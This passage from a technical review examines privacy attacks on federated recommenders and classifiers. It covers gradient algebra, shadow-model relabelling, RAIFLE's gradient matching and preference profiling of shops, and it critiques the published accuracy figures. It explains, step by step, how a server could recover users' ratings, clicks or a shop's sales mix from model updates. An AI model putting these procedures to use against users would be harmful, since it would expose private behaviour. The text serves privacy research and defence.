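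The original 2019 system from Huawei instead trains on clicks across the whole catalogue with a squared error. Its rows are also multiples of the user embedding, but its predicted scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a row's direction is a less reliable guide to what the user clicked. However, the device recomputes its user embedding each round from only the item embeddings, the user's clicks and some training settings, as Minto and colleagues explain. This ties the scale to the clicks within a single round, so the server may not need a second update.

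### What weakens the algebra

Many federated recommenders depart from the single plain gradient step, and how much this helps the user depends on the departure.

If a device takes several local steps before reporting, the user embedding changes between steps, so each row's total change mixes slightly different versions of it. In the worked example, two steps of size 0.1 would change the two film embeddings by about (0.398, 0.519) and (−0.261, −0.338). These changes are no longer exact multiples of each other, so the exact equations fail. But they are only about 0.2 degrees from pointing in opposite directions, so the difference in direction that separates clicks from negatives would largely remain after this much movement. Longer local training blurs it more.

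An attacker who can't solve the equations can use *gradient matching* instead. The attacker starts with made-up data, computes the update those data would produce, and adjusts the data until the computed update resembles the real one. *DRAUN* (2025), which studies attacks on federated systems that delete data on request, traces the method's development from single gradients to versions that handle several local training steps.

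In image recognition, batching is a serious obstacle to reconstruction attacks because the gradients from many pictures are added together in the same weights. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a continuing dispute over whether these attacks work only under favorable conditions, such as small batches. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that recover large batches and others that accumulate information over several rounds.

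The dispute matters less for a single user's matrix factorisation update, because each film has its own row and a batch of twenty ratings still changes twenty separate rows. Processing the ratings in several small batches has the same effect as taking several local steps. Singhal and colleagues used batches of five in their MovieLens experiments.

When a company such as a shop sends an update, the row for each product adds up the errors of many customers, each multiplied by a different user embedding, so the row no longer points along any one customer's embedding. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a training step usually includes at most one rating of any item. That may hold for a small step on sparse data, but it is hard to defend for an update that covers a whole day's sales.

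Many systems replace the plain gradient step with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the change to each number in the model according to that number's recent gradients. At Adam's first step, every number moves by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the first film in the worked example would move by about (0.1, 0.1) and the second by about (−0.1, −0.1). These changes no longer show the 3-to-4 ratio that revealed the direction of the user embedding, but they still have opposite signs.

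This only helps if Adam runs on the device, as it normally does in designs that combine it with federated averaging, such as *Blockchain-based Federated Recommendation with Incentive Mechanism* (2024). In other systems, the devices send ordinary gradients and the server runs Adam, so the same algebra still applies.

When a neural network replaces the dot product, the change to an item's embedding depends on the network's weights and the item as well as on the user. The embeddings of different items then move in different directions, and no row of the update is just a multiple of $\mathbf{u}$. Attackers of neural recommenders therefore have to guess ratings and compare the updates they would produce with the real one, rather than solve for the ratings directly.

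Gradient matching is harder to apply to recommenders because most versions assume the attacker can see every parameter, and here the user embedding is hidden. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, found that too many wrong answers fit the update when the embedding was hidden. When they added gradients from other training steps, much as the two-update proof does, the reconstruction errors fell. The extra gradients still had a clear effect when the steps were up to 230 apart. The attack worked best early in training and got worse as the model converged, which is when Gao and colleagues' shortcut applies.

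### How many ratings have attackers recovered?

Chai and colleagues prove their result but don't test how often it recovers ratings, and Gao and colleagues leave experiments to future work. The main measurements come from *PrivMVMF* (Mai and Pang, 2022), which used a MovieLens set with 914,676 ratings from 6,040 users. Its model had six numbers in each embedding and also learned from users' ages, genders, occupations and regions. The attacker was an honest-but-curious server that received each user's gradients unencrypted.

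The experiments covered two ways for the device to update the user embedding. In one, the device computes the best user embedding directly from a formula, as the 2019 Huawei system does, and the server's attack uses a single round. In the other, the device takes one gradient step per round, and the attack uses two rounds. The experiments also compared sending gradients only for rated films with sending them for the whole catalogue, where unrated films count as zeros of low weight.

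| How the device updates the user embedding | Gradients sent | Rounds used | Ratings recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | Rated films only | 1 | 99.1% |
| Direct formula | All films | 1 | 87.9% |
| Gradient step | Rated films only | 2 | 82.2% |
| Gradient step | All films | 2 | 81.8% |

The figures for rated films are strong evidence of a leak, since guessing at random among five star ratings would be right only 20% of the time. The true ratings always satisfy the equations, so the errors presumably come from the numerical solver, which can stall or converge to a wrong solution. In the two-round attack, Mai and Pang solve for all six numbers of the user embedding together instead of reducing the problem to one unknown scale, which may have made the attack less accurate.

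The figures for the whole catalogue are much harder to interpret, because Mai and Pang's formula appears to count every film in this case, including those the user never rated. The average user rated about 151 of 3,952 films, so an attacker who guessed that every film was unrated would be right about 96% of the time. Compared with that, 87.9% and 81.8% are poor scores, and they don't show how many of the real ratings the server recovered.

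Mai and Pang also tried adding random noise to the gradients. With noise of scale 0.5 or less, the attack still did more than 30 percentage points better than random guessing. When the device sent gradients only for rated films, noise of scale 2 made the attack almost no better than guessing at recovering ratings. The attack can therefore work with somewhat imprecise gradients, though these experiments cover only one dataset and one small model.

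Even when encryption hides the ratings, the server can infer a user's gender and age from which films they rated. In later work by the group behind the two-update proof, *Efficient Federated Matrix Factorization Against Inference Attacks* (2022), Chai, Wang and colleagues assume that the device encrypts its gradients but sends them only for rated films, so the server can see which films those are. Using only this list, the best of three standard classifiers predicted the gender of MovieLens 100K users with 73.3% accuracy and placed them in one of five age bands with 47.6% accuracy. The researchers report 58.8% and 27.7% for random guessing.

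The gender result is weaker than it looks because it is compared with a weak baseline. The baseline guesses each gender as often as it occurs among the users, and its score of 58.8% implies that about 71% of them share one gender. An attacker could therefore be right about 71% of the time by always guessing that gender, without looking at anyone's films.

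## Telling liked items from sampled negatives in click data

When a recommender scores items with a dot product, the server can separate a user's clicks from the sampled negatives by checking which way each item's embedding moved. Many recommenders instead use a neural network, and their embeddings don't move along a single line, but two published attacks still recover the clicks. One repeatedly guesses the labels and keeps the guesses that fit the update, while the other uses calculus to solve for them.

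### How the label shows in a neural model

Let $s_j$ be the score the network gives item $j$ before turning it into a probability $\hat{p}_j$, and let $y_j$ again be 1 for an item the user clicked and 0 for a sampled negative. The gradient for the item's embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_j} = (\hat{p}_j - y_j)\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \mathbf{v}_j}$$

The bracket is the same as in the dot-product model, negative for a click and positive for a sampled negative. The other factor is the direction in which moving the item's embedding raises its score fastest, which is no longer just the user embedding. Training still moves a clicked item's embedding in that direction and a sampled negative's in the opposite direction, so a server that can work out the direction for an item can infer its label.

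The server has most of what it needs for this. It knows the network's weights and the item embeddings it sent out, and lacks only the user embedding. In a network of ReLU units, which either pass a signal on or block it, the user embedding affects the direction only by determining which units are on. A server with the wrong user embedding might still get the direction roughly right for many items. (This is exact for one gradient step. Over many steps the weights and the user embedding change too, and it becomes an approximation.)

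### An attack by repeated guessing

The attack by Yuan and colleagues grew out of a small experiment. They trained a model on a user's data, then trained two more from the same starting item embeddings but with different random user embeddings. One used the original labels, and the other used them with one item's label reversed. That item's embedding usually ended up closer to the original when its label was correct. Picking the label that gave the closer embedding was right for 93.9% of MovieLens users with a neural model and 79.7% with a graph model. On two sparser datasets, accuracy was between 90% and 99.9%.

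A real attacker doesn't know all the other labels. Yuan and colleagues assume that the comparison still works if most of the labels are right, which leads to the following procedure:

1. The server lists the items whose embeddings changed.
2. It labels them at random, marking as many as "liked" as the ratio of negatives to real interactions implies.
3. It trains a shadow model on these labels, starting from the item embeddings it sent to the device and a random user embedding.
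4. It compares each item's embedding in the shadow model with the one the device uploaded. It takes the closest fifth to be correct guesses and fixes their labels.
5. It relabels the remaining items at random, trains a new shadow model and repeats the comparison, until it has named the expected number of liked items.

Suppose again that an update covers 100 items, of which the user liked 20. If the server marks 20 at random as liked, about four of them will be right. But about 64 of the 80 items it marks as negatives will also be right, so the first shadow model trains on data with 68 correct labels out of 100. Even the unluckiest guess, with no liked item marked correctly, would get 60 labels right. (Yuan and colleagues put the worst case at 50%, because they mark a quarter of the items as liked, although one liked item for every four negatives makes it a fifth.)

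If the server kept 20 items at random, about six of their labels would be wrong. Selecting items by distance has to produce fewer errors than this. The attack never corrects a label it has fixed, so mistakes carry over to every later shadow model. This probably explains why the attack is so sensitive to the number of labels it fixes at a time. On MovieLens with the neural model, fixing a tenth of the items per pass raised F1 to nearly 0.8, whereas fixing nine tenths cut it to below 0.3. Smaller steps require more shadow models, ten at most instead of five, but the server trains them on its own hardware and has no time limit.

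### Results for films, games and phone products

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens 100K film ratings, Steam users' game libraries and Amazon purchases of phone products. They turned every rating or purchase into a 1, and devices sampled four negatives for each. In each round, every device made 20 passes over its data, using the Adam optimiser and batches of 64. Training ran for up to 200 rounds.

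The neural model feeds the user and item embeddings, each 64 numbers long, into a three-layer network. The graph model first mixes the embeddings of the user and the items she has interacted with, using only the interactions on her device, and then scores the results with the same kind of network.

| Model | Attacker's method | MovieLens | Steam | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Random guessing | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
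| Neural | Clustering | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neural | Shadow models | **0.59** | **0.67** | **0.65** |
| Graph | Clustering | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Graph | Shadow models | **0.39** | **0.60** | **0.43** |

These F1 scores are well above random guessing in all six cases. The comparison with clustering is less impressive, because the clustering method is rather weak. It divides the items into two groups by their uploaded embeddings and picks the tighter group, assuming that the items a person likes resemble each other. But an uploaded embedding mostly reflects the item's embedding before the device updated it. The server has those starting embeddings, so it could have clustered the changes instead, which reflect the labels more directly. It also has the ratio of negatives to clicks, which is four to one, so it could have picked the smaller group. Nobody seems to have tested this simpler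 attack on these models, so it isn't clear how much the shadow models add.

The graph model leaked less on every dataset. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its user embeddings learn more of the user's taste, so less of it shows up in the item embeddings. To support this, they measured how far the embeddings moved during training. On MovieLens, the average squared distance for user embeddings was 0.43 in the graph model and 0.01 in the neural model.

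The explanation holds less well across datasets. In the neural model, user embeddings moved several times further on Steam and Amazon than on MovieLens, so the attack should have done worse on those two datasets, but it did better. The graph model may also resist the attack because a wrong label does more damage to the shadow model. Each guessed click may add an edge to the graph, and a false edge would change the embeddings of other items too.

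### Users with few interactions

Yuan and colleagues noticed that the attack did better on Steam and Amazon, where users average 31 and eight interactions, than on MovieLens, where they average 106. Within both MovieLens and Steam, users with fewer interactions were also more exposed, most clearly in the graph model. The researchers left Amazon out of this comparison because nearly all its users have short histories.

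They argue that in a graph model, a long history gives the user a more complicated embedding, so not having that embedding hampers the server more. The training settings suggest a second reason. With four negatives per interaction and batches of 64, a typical MovieLens device takes about 180 training steps in a round, a Steam device about 60 and an Amazon device only 20. The server doesn't know the order in which the device processed its data, so each additional step can move the shadow model further from the real one. Neither reason explains why, with both models, the attack scored lower on Amazon than on Steam.

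Greater exposure here means the attacker finds a larger share of what the user did. At the average F1 scores for the neural model, an attacker would correctly name about five of an Amazon user's eight products and about 63 of a MovieLens user's 106 films. The Amazon user is more exposed in this sense, even though the attacker identifies far fewer of her items. A new or occasional user therefore isn't safer just because the device has little to report.

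### Solving for the labels and the user embedding

Random relabelling wastes information, because when a shadow model's embedding for an item is too far from the real one, the server could calculate how changing the label would affect the distance. RAIFLE, the attack by Pham and colleagues, makes this calculation for every label at once and for the user embedding too.

Trying every combination of labels is out of the question, because 530 items have $2^{530}$ of them. RAIFLE makes the problem manageable by letting the labels take any value during the search. An item can be 0.3 liked, for instance, even though no real device would produce such a label. The server begins with random labels $\mathbf{y}'$ and a random user embedding $\mathbf{u}'$, then simulates the device's local training to get the item embeddings $V'$ and network weights $\theta'$ that these guesses would produce. It measures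 how far they are from the uploaded $\hat{V}$ and $\hat{\theta}$:

$$\text{mismatch}(\mathbf{y}', \mathbf{u}') = \text{dist}(\hat{\theta}, \theta') + \text{dist}(\hat{V}, V')$$

The server then differentiates through the whole simulated training run to compute how the mismatch would change with each label and each entry of the user embedding. It adjusts them all slightly to reduce the mismatch, simulates the training again and repeats this until the mismatch stops falling. It counts items whose final label is above 0.5 as liked.

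Pham and colleagues tested this on a neural model with the same embedding length and layer sizes as Yuan and colleagues' model. The server in this test only analysed what it received, though other parts of their paper study a server that alters the items.

| Dataset | Mean AUC | Median AUC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Steam | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.923 |

On MovieLens, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.003, so the attack recovered almost every user's history nearly perfectly. The attack is also fast and should take about 30 minutes for 30 MovieLens users on an ordinary computer, according to the instructions published with the code.

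The Steam results were uneven across users despite the high mean AUC of 0.960, with a standard deviation of 0.190. Because AUC lies between 0 and 1, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.196, which would require every user to score exactly 0 or 1. The results must have been close to that extreme, with about 4% of users near 0 and nearly everyone else near 1. A score near 0 is much worse than guessing, since it means the attack ranked the sampled negatives above the games the user owned.

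A real operator might be able to catch some of these failures because it knows the ratio of sampled negatives to liked items. RAIFLE's search makes no assumption about how many items the user liked. If the attack classified 80 of 100 items as liked when the ratio implied 20, the operator would know the result was wrong.

### Why one embedding per item helps the attacker

For a MovieLens device with 106 interactions and 424 negatives, the server doesn't know the 530 labels or the 64 numbers of the user embedding, which makes 594 unknowns. The device's update contains a changed embedding for each of the 530 items, or 33,920 numbers in all, so the server has over 50 numbers for every unknown, even before counting the network's weights.

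More importantly, the numbers are already sorted by item. Each label mainly affects its own item's embedding, so the server doesn't have to separate the effects of 530 labels. Pham and colleagues found that the attack needed only the item embeddings, not the changes to the network's weights.

They also attacked models that rank search results, where items have fixed features instead of their own embeddings. A simple ranking model has one weight per feature, and every click or non-click affects the same weights. With 46 weights, plain gradient matching reached an AUC of 0.87 for at most 40 results and 0.66 for up to 160. On a larger search dataset, with 136 weights and at most 120 results, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Having more weights than results therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds when the effects of different items are mixed together.

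Pham and colleagues also prove that, if each label affects the update linearly, the mismatch has no false minima where the search could get stuck. The proof doesn't cover the recommender experiments, in which the server must also find the user embedding and the device takes many steps with Adam. RAIFLE's success there has only been shown experimentally and might not carry over to other training settings.

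### How much better is gradient matching?

Pham and colleagues compare their F1 scores of 0.983 and 0.923 with the 0.593 and 0.671 that Yuan and colleagues obtained on the same two datasets. They conclude that gradient matching is far superior to a search by trial and error. (The paper puts the improvement at more than 0.3 on both datasets, though its Steam figures differ by only 0.25.)

The conclusion is plausible, but they took the older scores from Yuan and colleagues' paper instead of running both attacks on the same updates. The experiments differ in at least three ways.

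One is the Steam data. Yuan and colleagues had 3,753 users with an average of 31 interactions, while Pham and colleagues had 12,393 users with an average of 10.4. The number of games is almost the same, about 5,100 in each, so the smaller dataset looks like the larger one with the least active users removed. If so, the 8,640 additional users have only about 14,000 interactions between them, or 1.6 each. About 70% of the people in the RAIFLE test would then typically own one or two games. For someone with a single game, the attack only has to pick one item out of five. The median AUC of 1.000 may therefore say little about the more active players whom Yuan and colleagues attacked. (It may also help to explain the scores near 0. A user with one game gets an AUC of exactly 0 if the attack ranks that game last of the five.)

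How far the model has been trained matters more. Yuan and colleagues ran a whole federation, whereas Pham and colleagues gave each user a model with random parameters and a random user embedding, trained it for 20 passes and attacked the result. This resembles the first round of training. An untrained model gives most items a probability near 0.5, so clicks and negatives both produce large errors. If a well-trained model already gives a liked film a probability of 0.95, the error is only 0.05 and the film's gradient is ten times smaller, although Adam partly evens out the steps. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that their own attack became less successful as the model converged. RAIFLE's scores probably show what a server can learn under near-ideal conditions.

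The third difference is that the attack scoring 0.593 fixed a fifth of the labels at a time. With smaller steps, it reached nearly 0.8 on MovieLens, which halves the gap.

MovieLens is still the fairer comparison, since both papers used the same 943 users and much the same network. Even 0.8 is well below 0.983, and gradient matching would probably do better if both attacks were run on the same trained model. Such a test would be needed to show by how much, and it might also show whether light users are more exposed to gradient matching, as they are to the shadow-model attack. RAIFLE's results give some reason to doubt that they are, because its failures were on Steam, where histories are short, and not on MovieLens.

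Both attacks succeeded against the standard neural design, which is hard to reconcile with a claim in *Beyond Personalization* (2025), a paper that proposes a different federated design. It states that the uploaded embeddings in standard matrix factorisation and neural systems "reveal little about user-specific interaction patterns", because these systems don't tailor the item embeddings to each user. That may be true of the uploaded embeddings alone, but the server also has the embeddings it sent out, and both attacks start their simulations from those.

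### Attacks that use more than one update

MGradInv, the attack by Deng and colleagues, searches for a single guess that fits the gradients from several training steps. With only one gradient, wrong labels can fit well if an error in the guessed user embedding compensates for them, and the search may settle there. A second gradient makes this less likely.

MGradInv needs several gradients, while RAIFLE does well with one update. But that update covers 20 passes over the data, so it already contains traces of many steps, and it comes from an untrained model. MGradInv is probably more relevant to a server that receives single gradients.

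*Federated Recommendation with Additive Personalization* (2023) proposes FedRAP, which splits each item's embedding into a shared part and a part that stays on the device. The paper warns that a server could recover a device's gradient by comparing its uploads from two consecutive rounds, and advises that no device should take part twice in a row. This precaution looks too weak, because MGradInv can combine gradients from steps as far as 230 apart and RAIFLE needs only one round. *Beyond Personalization* also reports that the shared embeddings uploaded by some FedRAP devices still revealed patterns specific to their users.

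Other attackers also use interaction data from other people. He and colleagues' survey of membership inference describes CiCo-MIA, an attack by Chen and colleagues that builds its shadow model from the interaction data of several participants. The attack then examines how the result would change without a particular link between a user and an item, to separate a real interaction from other influences. He and colleagues report that the attack remains effective when devices add noise, although it kept only about 30% of its original performance in that test. Its main limitation is that the attacker needs representative interaction data to begin with, which the server in Yuan and colleagues' experiments did not have.

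*FedCRF* (2026), which proposes a recommender that works across several product domains, tests an attack with a similar requirement. The attacker intercepts an item's embedding, finds the items with the most similar embeddings and guesses that the people who interacted with those also interacted with the target. The attacker must already know who interacted with the similar items. The attack did best on a pair of datasets covering food and online retail, and its accuracy fell as it considered more neighbours. According to the paper, the method works when similar items share many users. If so, the attacker might do nearly as well with general knowledge of which items go together, so a good score isn't necessarily evidence of a leak from the update.

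### Sequential and language-model recommenders

The models that Yuan and colleagues and Pham and colleagues attacked all treat a user's history as an unordered set. Sequential recommenders instead predict the next item from the order of the earlier ones, but in theory many of them would leak in much the same way. If the model compares the true next item with the whole catalogue, a training step pulls that item's embedding towards the model's summary of the user's recent history and pushes every other item's embedding away. An attacker therefore has no sampled negatives to mistake for the true item. A long history would combine many such steps with different summaries, which would make the labels harder to recover. Neither RAIFLE nor the shadow-model attack was tried on this case in those papers.

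Recommenders built on language models change what the device sends. In *Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (2026), a separate text model turns each item's title and category into a list of numbers, and the participant sends a disguised version of that list. The paper argues that the server can't infer anyone's behaviour from these numbers because they contain no interaction data, and reports that the disguised version resisted attempts to reverse it.

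The argument does not account for which items a phone sends numbers for. If it sends them only for items in its user's history, a server that has the same text model can run it on every title in the catalogue and look for matches. The disguise replaces each item's numbers with those of a close neighbour, so an exact match might point to the wrong thriller, but it would still reveal that the user watches thrillers. Whether this matters depends on who the participants are, since a shop that sends numbers for its entire catalogue reveals nothing about any one customer this way.

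Some newer designs give each device its own language model. *Federated Recommender Agents* (2026) describes one that recommends items using learned "memories" of users and items, together with the titles of the user's ten latest interactions. Its privacy test uses a small sample, ten uploads from each of 100 users, and its results can't be compared directly with F1 scores for item embeddings because the formats differ.

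A language model can also expose a user's history without any training. He and colleagues point out that some recommenders put a person's past interactions into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. An attacker who sees the recommendations can try to work out which interactions the prompt contained. The survey reports that such attacks exploit the model's tendency to repeat items from the prompt or stick to its earlier recommendations. Keeping updates secret would not stop these attacks, because they don't use updates.

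## Inferring a shop's best and worst sellers from its model

A shop's update can reveal what the shop mostly sells, though it reveals little about any one customer. In *PPA*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe the Preference Profiling Attack, which the server can use to find out what sells. They say a commercial competitor would want to know a shopping mall's best- and worst-selling items.

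The earlier paper *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a participant could estimate how common each category was in the whole group's data. It gave the example of a store that uses the estimate to adjust its prices. Zhou and colleagues' attack profiles one chosen participant instead.

### Why a familiar category changes the model less

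A model trained on thousands of pictures of food makes only small errors on new ones, so further training on food hardly changes it. If the same model has seen only a few pictures of cosmetics, it makes larger errors on them, and further training on cosmetics changes it a lot. For example, if the model gives the correct category a probability of 0.95 for a typical food picture and 0.4 for a typical cosmetics picture, the errors are 0.05 and 0.6, so the error that training corrects at the model's output is twelve times as large for cosmetics.

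Zhou and colleagues call the size of the change the model's *sensitivity* to a category. To measure it, the server takes the model a participant uploaded, trains a copy on samples of category $c$ alone, and adds up how far the parameters moved:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i \left|\,\theta_i - \theta_i^{(c)}\right|$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the uploaded parameters, $\theta_i^{(c)}$ are the same parameters after the extra training, and $\alpha$ is the server's step size. A low $S_c$ suggests that category $c$ is common in the participant's data.

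They checked this on images of handwritten digits by training nine models to tell two digits apart, using mixes from 1:9 to 9:1. The sensitivity to a digit varied linearly with its share of the data. In a test with ten digits, one digit made up 50% of the data, another made up 2%, and the other eight had equal shares. The model was least sensitive to the most common digit and most sensitive to the rarest.

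Other researchers use similar measurements for purposes other than attacks. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2023) describes methods that estimate the mix of categories from gradients or errors, so that training works better when some categories are rare. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses changes in the last layer of each participant's model to estimate how varied that participant's data are. This work independently supports the idea that the mix of a participant's data can be inferred from its model. An operator might also already have such estimates without intending an attack.

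### How the attack works

The server first needs *auxiliary samples*, a small labelled set that covers every category and doesn't overlap with any participant's data. Zhou and colleagues suggest getting them from public sources. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The server trains shadow models on different mixes of the auxiliary samples, so it knows which category is most common in each.
2. It retrains copies of each shadow model on one category at a time and records the sensitivities.
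3. It trains a classifier to name the most common category from the pattern of sensitivities.
4. Once the federation is running, it measures the sensitivities of the target's uploaded model and feeds them to the classifier.
5. It sends the target a specially mixed model for the next round, which Zhou and colleagues call *selective aggregation*.
6. It repeats the last two steps until the classifier has named the same category several rounds in a row.

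The server could pick the category with the lowest sensitivity, but some categories are probably harder to learn than others, and a classifier can account for that.

In an ordinary federation, every shop starts the round from an average of everyone's models, which blurs the traces of any one shop's data. With selective aggregation, the server counters this by averaging the target's model with only a few others. If the target seems to sell mostly food, the server picks the shops whose models are most sensitive to food, because they probably sell very little of it. The target receives a model that is unusually sensitive to food, and its own training lowers that sensitivity. The classifier uses the difference in sensitivity before and after this training for each category.

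Suppose the ordinary average has a sensitivity to food of 5, and the target's training reduces it to 2, a fall of 3. A selectively mixed model might start at 9 and still end up near 2. That fall of about 7 is much easier to tell apart from the small changes in other categories. (These numbers are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found that the sensitivity after local training was about the same with either kind of averaging.) To look for the worst seller, the server instead mixes in the models with the lowest sensitivity to the category.

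This makes the server dishonest, since it changes how it combines updates. The shop would have trouble noticing. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, selective aggregation lowered the accuracy of the participants' models by only about one percentage point. Shops that compared the models they received would see differences, but these don't prove an attack, because some systems send out different models by design. *Co-clustering for Federated Recommender System* (2024), for example, groups participants by how they relate to a category of items and builds a model for the group. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that when a federation groups participants like this, even an honest-but-curious server can easily learn their preferences.

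A simple version of the classifier, which used one measurement of each model and no special mixing, was 51% accurate on product photographs, while the full version was 84% accurate. But the full version also uses the difference between two rounds, so the mixing may not account for the whole improvement.

### The shopping test

Zhou and colleagues simulated a federation of ten shops, each with 4,000 shopping records. The records came from Products-10K, a collection of product photographs from the research arm of JD, a Chinese online retailer, covering about 10,000 products that Chinese consumers often buy. The server had 1,500 auxiliary samples in total. The researchers picked one shop at random and tried to identify its largest category, its two largest and its three largest.

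| Categories to name | Correct answer | Attack's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Food | Food | 78% |
| Two | Food, clothing | Food, cosmetics | 78% |
| Three | Food, clothing, cosmetics | Food, cosmetics, clothing | 88% |

The output had to contain exactly the right categories, but in any order. The sample output for two categories is therefore a miss, and the one for three is a hit. This also explains how accuracy could be higher for three categories than for two, since confusing second place with third no longer matters. (The running text of the paper gives 78% for three categories, but its results table and abstract give 88%.)

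These figures are well above random guessing. The 1,500 auxiliary samples would fit ten categories at the 150 per category used in the main tests. If there were ten, a random guess would name the largest category 10% of the time and the exact top three less than 1% of the time. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a competitor could look at the shop's shelves or assume that a supermarket sells mostly food. Zhou and colleagues don't compare the attack with such informed guesses, and one randomly chosen shop isn't enough to show how accuracy varies between shops.

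It's also hard to say how far ahead food was. Food made up 35% of the target's records, and the paper gives its "dominance" as 32.5%, defined as the gap between the top two categories as a share of all records. That would leave 2.5% for the runner-up, and it would take at least 26 categories of that size to fill the other 65%. Elsewhere the paper combines a top share of 40% with a dominance of 50%, which is impossible under its definition. The researchers may have measured the gap as a share of the top category instead. In that case, the runner-up had about 24% and food was roughly one and a half times as large. Food was clearly in the lead either way, but identifying it as the best seller would be more impressive if the runner-up had 24% rather than 2.5%.

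The categories were very broad. A rival would learn more from the name of a best-selling snack than from the word "food", but identifying individual products would be much harder. At 150 auxiliary samples each, 10,000 products would require 1.5 million photographs. A shop with 4,000 records would also have no data on most of those products.

The test provides little evidence about worst sellers. Zhou and colleagues state that the attack works equally well for the smallest category, but they mainly tested it on the largest, and the shopping results list only top categories.

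Most importantly, the shops were training an image classifier, not a recommender. The model identified a product's category from a photograph. It did not represent customers or predict what anyone would buy.

### What makes the attack easier or harder

The attack's accuracy depends most on how far the top category leads the others. On digits and CIFAR10, accuracy was above 90% when the top category made up more than 40% of the data, and low when the top two were nearly the same size. A shop with one dominant line of goods is the easiest target, though outsiders probably already know what that line is. The attack is less reliable on a department store with several departments of similar size, where the top category would be harder to guess.

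Zhou and colleagues tested other conditions on photographs of faces, which the model sorted into seven expressions:

| Condition | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 89% |
| | 50 | 82% |
| | 100 | 83% |
| Auxiliary samples per category | 20 | 67.5% |
| | 100 | 82% |
| | 150 | 86% |
| Local passes over the data per round | 1 | 88% |
| | 20 | 87% |

Adding participants makes little difference to the attack because the server chooses which models to mix with the target's. With ordinary averaging, each shop's share of the result would shrink as the federation grew. More participants may even help the server by giving it more models to choose from.

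The auxiliary samples are a bigger constraint. Even 20 per category gave an accuracy far above the 14% expected from guessing, but about one answer in three was wrong. All the samples came from the same collection as the participants' data. A real server might have to use samples that look different from the shop's own, and the experiments didn't measure how much that would reduce accuracy.

Accuracy also varied between participants. In the test with one local pass, it was 100% for one of the four targets and 74% for another. Noise added by the participants reduced the attack's accuracy, but it also made the shared model worse.

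A lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent the attack. For the product photographs, training the shadow models took about 79 minutes, which the server can do before the federation starts. Measuring the sensitivities took about three minutes.

### Estimating every category's share

Later attacks try to recover the full breakdown of a participant's data, such as 35% food and 24% clothing, usually without altering the training. In *Decaf*, Dai, Zhou and Fu (2024), who all worked on the earlier attack, criticise it for finding only the top few categories and for relying on selective aggregation, which makes it easier to detect. The *Decaf* attack needs only an honest-but-curious server.

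It begins by finding the categories a shop doesn't have. The last layer of a classifier has a set of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each category $i$. One training step changes them in proportion to

$$\sum_n (y_{ni} - \hat{p}_{ni})\,\mathbf{h}_n$$

where $n$ runs over the shop's samples, $y_{ni}$ is 1 if sample $n$ belongs to category $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{p}_{ni}$ is the model's predicted probability, and $\mathbf{h}_n$ contains the signals from the layer before. In many networks these signals are never negative. If the shop has nothing in category $i$, then $y_{ni}$ is always 0, the bracket is always negative, and none of the category's weights can rise. The same kind of bracket separates clicks from sampled negatives in a recommender.

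A rise in any of these weights therefore proves that the shop has something in the category. A very rare category might not cause a rise, because its upward pull could be too weak to outweigh the downward push from all the others. In the experiments, though, the method made no mistakes, even with a category that made up only 1% of a participant's data.

For the remaining categories, the server trains the shared model on a few samples of each and records the change each category causes. It then finds the mix of these changes that best reproduces the participant's update and takes its proportions as the shares. Two auxiliary samples per category were enough, far fewer than the earlier attack used. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) also uses changes in the last layer and a small auxiliary set.

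Dai and colleagues report that the estimated shares are close to the real ones, but an estimate can be close and still get the best seller wrong. They tested the attack on photographs of ten types of clothing and accessories, as a stand-in for product recommendation. Nine of the ten simulated participants had uneven data. According to the published figures, the attack correctly identified the largest category for only three of the nine, and one of those three had only one category. For another participant, the largest category made up 27% of the data, but the attack estimated 13% and ranked it fifth of seven. The estimates tend to be too even, so they are better for inferring which categories a shop stocks than which it sells most.

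Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whispers of Data* that changes in the last layer also depend on how much data a participant has and how long it trains. The server may not know these, although participants in federated averaging normally report how much data they have. The attack first estimates the amount of data by simulating participants with different amounts of data. It then tracks how well the uploaded model recognises each category from round to round, since a model usually does worse on categories it has rarely seen.

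They also re-ran the Preference Profiling Attack for comparison, and it did very badly. They measured the total error across all categories, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On digits with very uneven shares, their attack had an error of 0.08, the attack by Dai and colleagues 0.09, and the Preference Profiling Attack 1.12. Guessing that every category has an equal share would give an average error of about 0.9.

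This isn't a failed replication, though, because the attack was designed only to name the top category. To get shares from it, Ma and colleagues treated the classifier's confidence in each category as that category's share. Suppose food is a shop's largest category, with 35% of the records, and the classifier is certain that food is the largest. The method would then give food a share of 100%, overestimating it by 65 points and underestimating the other categories by 65 points in total. The error would be 1.3 even though the attack had named the top category correctly. Ma and colleagues' setup also ruled out selective aggregation.

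The same paper's tests on nearly even data are much less informative than its tests on uneven data, which do show a leak. Each category's share varied by at most a tenth from the average, so guessing equal shares would give an error of about 0.05. Ma and colleagues' attack had an error of 0.044 on digits, which is hardly better.

Sharing something other than model parameters doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of inference. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) treats it as a threat even when participants share only their models' predictions on public data.

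### From classifiers to recommenders

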